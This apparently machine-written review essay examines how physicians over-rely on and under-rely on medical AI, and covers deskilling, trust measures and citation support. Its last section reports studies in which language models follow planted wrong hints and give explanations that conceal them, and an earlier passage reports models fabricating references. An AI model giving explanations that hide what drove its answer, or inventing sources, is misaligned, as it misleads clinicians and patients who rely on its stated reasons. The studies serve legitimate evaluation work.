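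In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The AI's failure to mark anything seems to have made the readers less likely to find cancers they could find on their own. With only ten readers and a deliberately high number of AI errors, the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But this is stronger evidence of people being misled than either of the larger drops, because the readers did worse with the AI than they did unaided.

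Heat maps did not solve the problem of AI errors misleading physicians in the 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more recent breast imaging experiment that used subtler errors. The researchers shifted 30 per cent of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. The radiologists read the images unaided, with the AI, and with the AI plus heat maps, in sessions at least a month apart. The AI could mislead them as well.

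People may respond to bad advice similarly regardless of its source. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. If that holds generally, reminding physicians that a machine is fallible will have a limited effect, since they presumably know that colleagues are fallible too.

### Patients who contradict the AI

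*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians lose faith in bad AI advice once they see what happens to their patients. The study included 223 physicians in two experiments. The AI classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a treatment, but it generated no text and gave no reasons.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". The AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label.

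Physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others. After 60 patients, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (70 minus 20), so the physicians still wrongly believed that the drug worked better for patients with the label.

The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the error. A typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, and about 19 of the 30 recovered. She treated only about 17 of those labelled less sensitive, and about 14 recovered. The "highly sensitive" patients recovered more often only because more of them got the drug. To discover this, she had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate. She also left only about three "highly sensitive"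 patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. The rating of 69.5 is close to the 70 per cent recovery rate among treated patients, so physicians may have forgotten to subtract the patients who would have recovered anyway.

In the second experiment, the drug did nothing for anyone. Physicians still trusted the labels and failed to realize the drug was useless.

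Following the AI's label was sensible at first, since the physicians had no other information about the patients. They also did not follow it blindly, as they treated more than half of the patients for whom the AI predicted little benefit. Physicians who thought the classification reliable were not clearly more likely to act on it. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a version of the study that did not attribute the labels to an AI. The difficulty may therefore be in learning from outcomes that depend on one's own choices, whether or not the labels come from an AI.

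Learning is harder still on a ward, where outcomes arrive late and physicians rarely see what would have happened under a different decision. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance to notice the overall error rate.

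### Ignoring good advice

Physicians also make the opposite mistake. The 227 radiologists in Rajpurkar's research gained nothing on average from AI, and Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, sometimes with the patient's clinical history and sometimes with estimates from CheXpert, an image classifier that gave probabilities without reasons. The researchers judged the radiologists' estimates against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

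The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. An ideal combination of the AI's estimate and the radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them. But seeing the AI's estimates narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by only 18 per cent. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate.

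Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two opinions with a formula:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. Someone who weighed both opinions perfectly would have b and d equal to 1. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and the researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.87.

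Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an abnormality is present, which is odds of 1, and the AI's output is nine times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. Giving the AI full weight would raise her odds to 9, or a probability of 90 per cent, but a weight (b) of 0.26 would raise them only to about 1.8, or 64 per cent.

But automation neglect alone would not eliminate the AI's benefit. A radiologist who moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough is still closer to the truth than if she had not moved it. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

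Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a hazy patch and estimates the probability at 60 per cent, while the AI's estimate is 40 per cent. Because 40 per cent is well above the usual rate, she counts it as further evidence and raises her estimate. But the AI's estimate is probably based on the same patch, so the lower figure is a reason to lower hers. In about a fifth of the radiologists' assessments, the AI's prediction pointed in opposite directions depending on whether it was considered alone or together with their own reading. AI help made them less accurate in those cases.

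On average, the AI's estimates helped radiologists when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and hurt them when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's estimates with their own judgment properly, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to both.

The radiologists made these mistakes despite some training. Before they began, they read about the AI's accuracy, saw its output for 50 example patients and had to answer questions about it correctly. *Do as AI say*, an earlier study of physicians' susceptibility to wrong advice, suggests more targeted training, with physicians practising on cases chosen to show a system's strengths and weaknesses. That might help with automation neglect, but it's less obvious that it would teach physicians to allow for the overlap between their own reading of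 an image and the AI's.

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of error directly. In 2023, 125 clinicians looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each clinician read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI's prediction, and once with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and 75 were less experienced, and that the AI was right in 80 per cent of cases.

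Rejecting correct advice lowered the clinicians' performance more than following incorrect advice did. They tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain, which is when a second opinion should help most. Annotations made them less likely to reject it, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. When the annotated advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (1.49 to 2.28). That figure excludes scans on which the annotated advice was wrong, so it overstates what a hospital would gain from installing the system.

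*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six experiments from 2021 to 2025 in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee MRIs, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy recordings. The AI was simulated and was right about 80 per cent of the time. When it disagreed with the clinicians' first answer, they kept that answer 72 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their answer at least four times as often as they gave it up. They also kept their own mistakes nearly twice as often as they corrected them when the AI was right.

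All the participants had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and the veterinary radiologists who did this hardly ever changed their minds. Committing first may therefore explain some of the stubbornness that Cabitza and colleagues found. In the spinal X-ray experiment, however, the seven orthopaedic specialists were more likely to correct a mistake than to keep it.

### Which error does more harm?

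The experiments with planted errors suggest that over-reliance is the main danger, while the brain-scan study points to under-reliance. Most of the conflict comes from comparing the damage from each wrong answer with the damage across all patients. Dratsch and colleagues measured how badly radiologists did on the cases where the advice was wrong. Gaube and colleagues measured the overall effect on performance in reading brain scans, and the advice was right four times out of five. Clinicians in that study therefore had four chances to reject good advice for every chance to follow bad advice.

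Suppose a physician rejects 20 per cent of a model's right answers and follows 60 per cent of its wrong ones. She sees 100 patients with each of three models:

| Model is right in | Right answers she rejects | Wrong answers she follows |
|---|---|---|
| 95 cases | 19 | 3 |
| 75 cases | 15 | 15 |
| 50 cases | 10 | 30 |

Her habits are the same throughout. With the best model, nearly all her mistakes come from rejecting good advice, and with the worst model, three quarters come from following bad advice. The two errors are equally common when

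model accuracy = f / (f + j)

where f is the share of wrong answers she follows and j is the share of right answers she rejects. Here that is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent.

In clinical studies, model accuracy can be well above or below such a point. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest imaging in which GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions, was right 76 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, which had to read the images itself, was right 27 per cent of the time. With GPT-5, the physician in the example would reject right answers about as often as she followed wrong ones. With GPT-4o, she would reject about 5 right answers and follow about 44 wrong ones.

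Counting errors in this way exaggerates the harm from over-reliance. Rejecting a right answer always leaves the physician wrong, but following a wrong one does harm only if she would otherwise have been right, as with the skin photographs. If that is true in half of the cases where she follows a wrong answer, the effective value of f falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and under-reliance does more harm when the model is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

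Over-reliance can still be the greater danger if the errors it causes are more severe. The model's errors might mostly be missed brain bleeds, for example, while the physician's own are mostly false alarms that lead to a second scan. If each mistake she accepts from the model does five times as much harm as each one she makes by rejecting good advice, f rises to 1.5 in the formula, and over-reliance remains the greater danger until the model is right 88 per cent of the time.

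As models improve, under-reliance should account for a growing share of the avoidable errors, at least if physicians' habits stay the same. Those habits may change, though. Someone who has seen a model be right in 50 cases in a row has less reason to check the next one, so f may well rise as errors become rarer. Dratsch and colleagues relied on a similar effect when they began with ten correct suggestions.

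Telling physicians to trust a model more, or less, reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, they would have to recognize which answers are likely to be wrong. One clue comes from the skin disease experiment by Xu and colleagues. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when an image contained atypical features or unrelated artefacts. A physician might therefore be right to override the model when a ruler or a pen mark lies across the mole, but wrong to do so when her only reason is that she can't see what it has detected.

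### Skill after long use

A physician can catch a model's mistakes only as long as she can still diagnose without it. If years of assistance weaken that ability, she will correct fewer errors, even if she remains suspicious of the model.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the video as the endoscopist looks for them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared procedures performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those performed without it in the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The confidence interval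 for this fall of 6.0 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Whether AI caused the fall is in dispute. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that continuous exposure to AI might reduce detection in unassisted procedures. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautions in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against blaming AI alone, because other factors may have influenced the results. Sánchez lists possible factors, including a general trend over time, the season and a change in the kind of patient.

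HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over as in younger people, and 1.8 times as high in men as in women. These differences are much larger than the one associated with AI. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with lower odds of detection (0.69 times, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89). They could not adjust for everything that might have changed at the four centres within a few months. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have helped greatly in determining whether AI was responsible.

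Even if AI was the cause, the endoscopists may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, in which case "deskilling" is the wrong word. Three months seems a short time for experienced endoscopists to lose an ability built up over years. They may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less carefully when none appeared, much as the breast-screening readers overlooked cancers that their AI had left unmarked. Attention might return after a few days without AI, whereas lost skill would take retraining. The study did not follow the endoscopists for long enough to distinguish the two.

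The loss also has to be weighed against the benefit of AI when it is on. Sánchez cites two randomized trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent. If AI adds about 9 points when it is on, the smaller of these two gains, and regular use lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, a clinic would still find more adenomas overall than it would without AI, provided it used AI in more than 40 per cent of its colonoscopies. This calculation is rough, because the figures come from different countries and patients, but it suggests that the risk is greatest for endoscopists who move between rooms with and without AI, or whose system breaks down.

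There is hardly any evidence on how using language models affects physicians' ability to diagnose without them. When Sánchez searched the literature in the summer of 2026, the Polish study was the only direct evidence on unassisted performance after exposure to medical AI, and spotting growths on a video is quite different from building a differential diagnosis. An internist who consults a model about every difficult case might get worse at thinking of rare diseases unaided, or might learn from the model's suggestions and get better. Finding out would require testing the same physicians without the model every few months, alongside colleagues who don't use one.

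## What makes physicians trust a model, and is that trust well placed?

Many physicians worry about losing their skills to AI. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 88 per cent had at least some concern about this (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). In another 2026 survey, 77 per cent of doctors and 70 per cent of nurses were concerned about deskilling, and 74 per cent of all clinicians named hallucinations as a major concern (Wolters Kluwer, *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*). The survey's definition of deskilling includes getting worse at spotting an AI's bad recommendations (Fierce Healthcare, *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns*).

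These fears have not kept physicians from using AI. In the survey O'Reilly reports, 81 per cent used it professionally, more than double the share in 2023, though only 17 per cent used it to help with diagnosis. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 52 per cent of doctors use AI daily. Yet when epocrates surveyed 519 clinicians, 82 per cent cited lack of trust as a problem, as did 89 per cent of those actively using AI. Wolters Kluwer and epocrates both sell reference products that compete with chatbots, so they are not neutral. Still, frequent use is a poor sign of trust.

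### How researchers measure trust

Most researchers measure trust by asking participants to rate it. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, participants answered "How much do you trust the AI system?" for every image. Such ratings can depend little on accuracy. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), the average trustworthiness rating was 4.26 for high-accuracy AI answers, 4.06 for low-accuracy AI answers, and 3.85 for doctors' answers.

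Other researchers ask physicians how confident they are in their own decisions. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an assistant with 16 clinicians, who gave it a fairly high trust score of 5.18 out of 7. They became significantly more confident with its help, but not significantly more accurate. The study could have been too small to detect a real gain in accuracy, but the rise in confidence isn't evidence of one.

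A third method is to show physicians two answers and ask which is better. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare answers from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which was which. The answers were to 620 questions that other physicians had typed into OpenEvidence. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five criteria, including accuracy. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, and about half the physicians had accounts with it. Its lead in accuracy also held among those without accounts.

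Specialists who compare answers in their own field probably reward accuracy to some extent, but they also reward other things. Every model did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5, which came last, wrote the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons. OpenEvidence had its biggest lead on source quality, where its win rate was 39 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The physicians who made those source ratings saw the text of the answers without citations, so they can hardly have been judging the sources themselves and may have been judging how well informed the answer sounded.

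Physicians' trust is well placed if it rises when the model is right and falls when the model is wrong. Researchers cannot establish this from questionnaires, confidence ratings or preferences unless they also check the model's answers case by case. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that evaluations based on trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when clinical AI is useful.

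### Models that search before they answer

An agentic model can search the literature, use a clinical calculator or examine part of an image before it answers, and it can show the physician these steps. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 24-year-old woman with palpitations and poorly controlled asthma. The model first considered adenosine, the standard drug for her heart rhythm. It then searched for guidance on adenosine in asthma, found a warning about airway spasm and switched to verapamil, the reference answer. Without tools, the same model recommended adenosine.

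The study used 315 cases with images, drawn from sources such as medical exams and textbooks. In June 2025 Yan and colleagues ran each case through OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and GPT-4o. Three physicians compared the reasoning of the two o3 versions, then ranked all three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt each one.

The physicians preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 265 cases (84 per cent). The researchers worked out why from the physicians' notes and the model's record of tool use:

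| Main reason for trust (265 cases) | | Main reason for distrust (50 cases) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited literature or guidelines | 44.9% | Circular reasoning or overthinking | 42.0% |
| Pointed to the relevant part of the image | 26.0% | Misapplied the evidence it found | 30.0% |
| Corrected itself | 24.9% | Misread the image | 20.0% |
| Used a clinical calculator | 4.2% | Left contradictions between tools unresolved | 8.0% |

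Circular reasoning here meant that the model kept searching or criticizing itself without getting closer to a diagnosis, which also made its reasoning tedious to read. The comparison may have favoured the version with tools because its reasoning came from the ChatGPT website, the only place that showed the complete steps, while the other version ran through OpenAI's programming interface.

Physicians' distrust of o3's reasoning was better placed than their trust. With tools, o3 gave the right answer in only about 110 of the 315 cases, even though it could name up to five possibilities. Where physicians had preferred its reasoning, the answer was right only about 40 per cent of the time. Where they had rejected its reasoning, at most 6 of the 50 answers can have been right, because they ranked o3's answer first in all but 5 of the cases it got right, but in only one of those 50.

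A physician can prefer one model's reasoning to another's without believing it. The rankings have a similar problem, because physicians had to put one of the three answers first in every case. Yan and colleagues call these rankings "behavioral trust" and count 49 wrong answers that physicians ranked first as over-reliance, which is 24 per cent of the model's wrong answers. But if all three answers were wrong, the physician could not avoid being counted as over-reliant, and if two were right, one of them had to count as unfairly distrusted. Nobody in the study had to act on an answer, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a physician would follow bad advice.

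### Do the citations support the claims?

Citations were the most common reason for trust, but the task did not require the physicians to open any of them. One guiding question for their rankings was whether they would adopt the answer without extensively checking the literature, so not checking was treated as a sign of trust. The physicians did notice some misuse of evidence, as the table shows. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 77 per cent of clinicians said they verify AI output, for instance by opening the citations or looking in a trusted database, but nobody observed them doing it.

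Checking matters because citations can fail in several ways, most crudely by referring to a work that does not exist. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that 27 per cent of GPT's references on neurocritical care and 50 per cent of Grok's were fabricated, many with plausible authors and journal titles. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* reports that, in one test condition, about 62 per cent of GPT-5's article citations and 36 per cent of its book citations could be fully verified.

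Models that search the literature seldom invent references, but the references they find often don't fully support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 genuine citations by three recent agentic models, most of them by DeepSeek-V4. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4 per cent of cases, partly supported it in 46.7 per cent, and was the wrong paper in 15.9 per cent. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results for medical questions. An automated checker found that the cited page supported 47.1 per cent of the 12,175 statements it could score. GPT-4o with web search did better in a test by Wu and colleagues (2025). About 30 per cent of its statements lacked support, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026).

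These percentages depend heavily on how much of a claim the source has to cover. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, asked 222 questions, and told the models to back every claim with an exact quotation. A claim passed only if the quotation was genuine and supported every detail. For the best models, 72 to 78 per cent of claims passed. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98 per cent of its claims, but only 37 per cent passed.

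In one failure, Claude recommended that a pregnant woman take 81 milligrams of aspirin daily from the twelfth week to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation supported the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the twelfth week. In most failures, the quotation likewise supported only part of the claim. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the same guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of Claude's claims that were fully supported rose to 85 per cent. So Claude had usually read the evidence but quoted too little of it. An incomplete quotation is less dangerous for a physician than an invented fact, but she has to open the guideline to tell them apart, and the quotation was supposed to save her that work.

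The test was also easy, because the researchers had generated the questions from the guidelines and knew they contained the answers. Even when a guideline fully supports a claim, the claim can be out of date or wrong for the patient.

Physicians have some reason to trust a model's citations, at least when they read them. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of questions where most of the physicians who read the cited passages thought at least one supported its answer, and on 65.8 per cent of the others. A supportive passage was therefore a useful sign that the answer was right, though these physicians still tended to give up correct answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. The mere presence of a citation is a much weaker reason for trust. Chanda and colleagues mention research in which citations raised non-experts' trust in a model's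 answers even when chosen at random.

### What physicians look for in a model's work

Physicians can judge more than citations. For *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu and colleagues had physicians assess entire investigations, from first question to treatment plan. In each of nine cases, six language models and three physicians (a senior specialist, a junior specialist and a non-specialist) questioned the same virtual patient. The researchers evened out the writing style of each case's nine analyses. They drew seven criteria from interviews with 11 physicians about how they judged such work. Another 37 physicians then scored the analyses on each criterion and ranked them from best to worst.

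Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 ranked highest, with the senior specialists just behind and the non-specialists last. Clinical acceptability, meaning whether someone could safely act on an analysis in practice, best predicted its rank (a weight of 0.58 in the statistical model). This is unsurprising, because clinical acceptability is close to an overall verdict. The logic of the questions put to the patient (0.44) counted at least as much as the accuracy of the diagnosis (0.36), although physicians had said in the interviews that a correct diagnosis mattered most. The difference between those two weights is small enough to be chance.

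The physicians' comments show what made them lose trust in a model. One model diagnosed tuberculosis without requesting the relevant tests. Another suggested large volumes of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, which a weak heart could not have handled. Some models repeated questions or focused too narrowly on a single test result. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnosed a rare neurological case that most of the other models got wrong, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support the diagnosis with evidence. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are unlikely to adopt such an answer when the stakes are high, even though rejecting this one would have been a mistake.

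The researchers also compared the physicians' scores with the models' top-1 accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark built from real clinical cases. More accurate models generally got higher scores, but the gains seemed to shrink among the most accurate models, though six models are too few to show this reliably. The two measures differ because the benchmark gives no credit for sensible questions or a workable treatment plan, and physicians care about both. Physicians may be right to mark down an accurate model for skipping a test, because an unconfirmed diagnosis can lead to months of the wrong treatment.

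However, the physicians could see a reference answer next to each analysis. The study therefore shows what they value when they know which answer is right, which they don't in the clinic. In the pilot phase, scores for accuracy and for sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.76. This might mean that good reasoning is a sign of a good answer, but reasoning also looks sounder to someone who already knows its conclusion is correct.

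### Telling physicians when to trust

A system can show physicians how often it is right, so they don't have to infer its reliability from its prose. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend showing physicians how well the system did on similar past cases. A controlled study of 272 participants supports this: showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

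The study, originally reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), recruited American adults online rather than physicians and asked them to guess from census data whether a person earned more than 80,000 dollars a year. The AI, a classifier, was right in 32 of the 40 cases. One group had no AI, and one saw only its prediction. Each of the other three saw the prediction and either the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. The last three columns of the table compare the odds of following the AI with those in the prediction-only group.

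| Shown with the prediction | Correct decisions | AI right | AI wrong, signal low | AI wrong, signal high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 78.0% | | | |
| Nothing more | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence in this case | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy in similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.5–0.6 | 1.9 |

Stating the AI's overall accuracy seems to have made people follow it somewhat more whether it was right or wrong, though only the increase when it was right was statistically significant. The overall figure is the same for every prediction, so it cannot help anyone decide which ones to doubt. The two signals that varied from case to case did help. With them, people followed the AI more when it was right, and less when it was wrong and the signal was low.

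In the original results, people made slightly more correct decisions with confidence scores than with similar cases, although the title *Beyond Confidence Scores* might suggest the opposite. Gurney and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the original study, write that the similar-case signal was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". In those cases, though, people who saw the signal were more likely to follow the AI's mistake than people who saw only the prediction. They were less likely to follow it than people who saw the confidence score, but that difference was not significant.

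The study also could not have shown that one signal catches errors the other misses, because Behzad and colleagues chose only cases where both signals were above 80 per cent or both were below it. They also told participants after each decision whether it was right, which gave them a chance to learn how useful the signal was. Physicians rarely get such quick feedback. The idea may well carry over to medicine, but this study does not establish that.

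### How the signal works, and where it would fail

To find similar people, Behzad and colleagues trained a second model to predict where the first would go wrong. It was a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, such as whether someone is over 40 or works full time. Everyone who ends up on the same branch counts as similar. The signal is then a simple fraction:

accuracy in similar cases = similar past cases the AI got right / all similar past cases

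The tree was not very accurate. It scored 66 per cent on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

A hospital could calculate the same fraction for a language model if it had enough past patients with confirmed diagnoses and a sensible way to decide which of them were similar to the new patient. It would have to rerun the old cases whenever it changed the model. Finding similar patients is harder, because the disease is what the physician is trying to find out, so the hospital can match a new patient only by what it knows so far, such as symptoms and scans.

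Suppose 100 earlier patients had a cough, night sweats and an opacity in the upper lung. Of these, 95 had tuberculosis and 5 had a rare fungal infection, but the model diagnosed tuberculosis in all 100. Its accuracy in similar cases is therefore 95 per cent. If the next patient has the same findings but the fungal infection, his physician will see a diagnosis of tuberculosis and an accuracy of 95 per cent, even though the model misdiagnosed all 5 earlier patients with his disease.

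The hospital could define similarity more narrowly, for example by counting only patients who had also travelled to a region where the fungus is common. That might leave four patients, three of whom the model diagnosed correctly. Its accuracy would then be 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 19 to 99 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use to the physician. With 100 such patients and the same accuracy, the interval would run from about 65 to 83 per cent, but a hospital may take decades to see that many patients with a rare disease.

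Showing the number of similar cases beside the percentage would help with the second problem, because a physician can see that four patients are too few. But it would make the first problem worse, because 95 right out of 100 looks like a record she can rely on.

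## Is the reasoning the model shows the reasoning that produced its answer?

A physician can learn how often a model has been right from its record on similar patients, but she has only its stated reasons to explain why it gave a particular answer. Those reasons can be plausible without being faithful to the reasoning that produced the answer, as with the rationale for the tuberculosis diagnosis that left out the clinic's code printed on the X-ray.

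Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, compare a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons to a medical student who has memorized that confused elderly patients usually have delirium. The student will often be right but will fail when the answer depends on a subtle ECG finding.

Researchers can't tell from a model's written reasoning alone what caused its answer, so they have to run experiments. They can change the input and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions what they changed. They can also change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes with it.

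### Planting a cue in the question

Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, asked six vision-language models questions about chest X-rays and altered the accompanying text or the image. According to Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, the planted cues included a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer and a box marking part of the image. If a fake opinion that the patient has pneumonia changes a model's answer to pneumonia, a faithful explanation has to mention that opinion and not just a hazy patch in the lung.

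An automated evaluator scored each explanation on clinical fidelity (whether it is medically sound), causal attribution (whether it credits what influenced the answer) and confidence calibration (whether it sounds as certain as it should). Four radiologists also rated explanations to check the evaluator. The evaluator's agreement with them was 0.67 for attribution, 0.39 for fidelity and only 0.09 for confidence, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. All three figures fell within the range of agreement among the radiologists, so some of the radiologists must have hardly agreed with each other about confidence. Moll and colleagues advise caution with the confidence score.

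The models' accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of their explanations. Some open models answered as accurately as the commercial ones, but the commercial models scored 25.0 per cent on attribution, which is still low, and the open ones scored 1.4 per cent. Their fidelity scores were much closer, at 36.1 and 31.7 per cent respectively. A hospital could therefore get very different explanations from two equally accurate models.

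In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models released in 2025 on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of American medical licensing questions. They asked each question with and without a planted cue, a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer.

| | Accuracy without the hint | Accuracy with the wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
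|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

A model that chooses option B after being told that B is correct is partly following instructions. The explanations are more worrying, because GPT-5 and Gemini justified the wrong option without mentioning the hint. If a physician includes her suspicion in the prompt and gets an explanation like that, she may mistake it for independent confirmation.

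Afolabi and colleagues may have missed some acknowledgements, since they searched for set phrases and limited each explanation to two to four sentences. An explanation can also reasonably leave out something that had little effect on the answer. In another test, they preceded each question with three examples whose correct answer was always option B. The models wrongly chose B only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, so there was hardly any influence for the explanations to mention.

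Claude chose the wrong option about as often when its explanation mentioned the hint (41 of 51 cases) as when it didn't (39 of 49). Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, found a stronger example using pictures of coloured shapes. When marks on the image pointed to a wrong colour, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that colour in 44 of 50 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation didn't mention the marks. When the researchers added a sentence recommending the same wrong colour, the model answered wrongly in 49 scenes, but its explanation mentioned neither cue in only 6 of them.

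Anyone who measured only disclosure would conclude the model had improved. Of those 49 explanations, 35 were also incomplete because they mentioned the sentence but not the marks. Asking the model to state its evidence and name any cues didn't improve its answers either. On 40 matched scenes, unacknowledged errors fell from 6 to 0, but total errors stayed at 39.

Which text the physician reads also matters. Many recent models generate a long reasoning text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two texts in 12 open models, using general-knowledge and science questions on which the models had followed misleading hints. In 55 per cent of the 10,506 cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning text but not in the answer. Both texts contained such words in 32 per cent of cases, and neither did in 12 per cent. The share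 of cases with these words only in the reasoning text was 20 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and 95 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash.

Young's method probably exaggerates the gap. It counts words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear by chance in a reasoning text thousands of words long. Young also cites companion work in which the choice of detection method alone shifted measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. Still, a gap this large is probably not just an artefact of the method, and it suggests that a physician who sees only the final answer is reading the less informative text.

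### Removing a finding from the case

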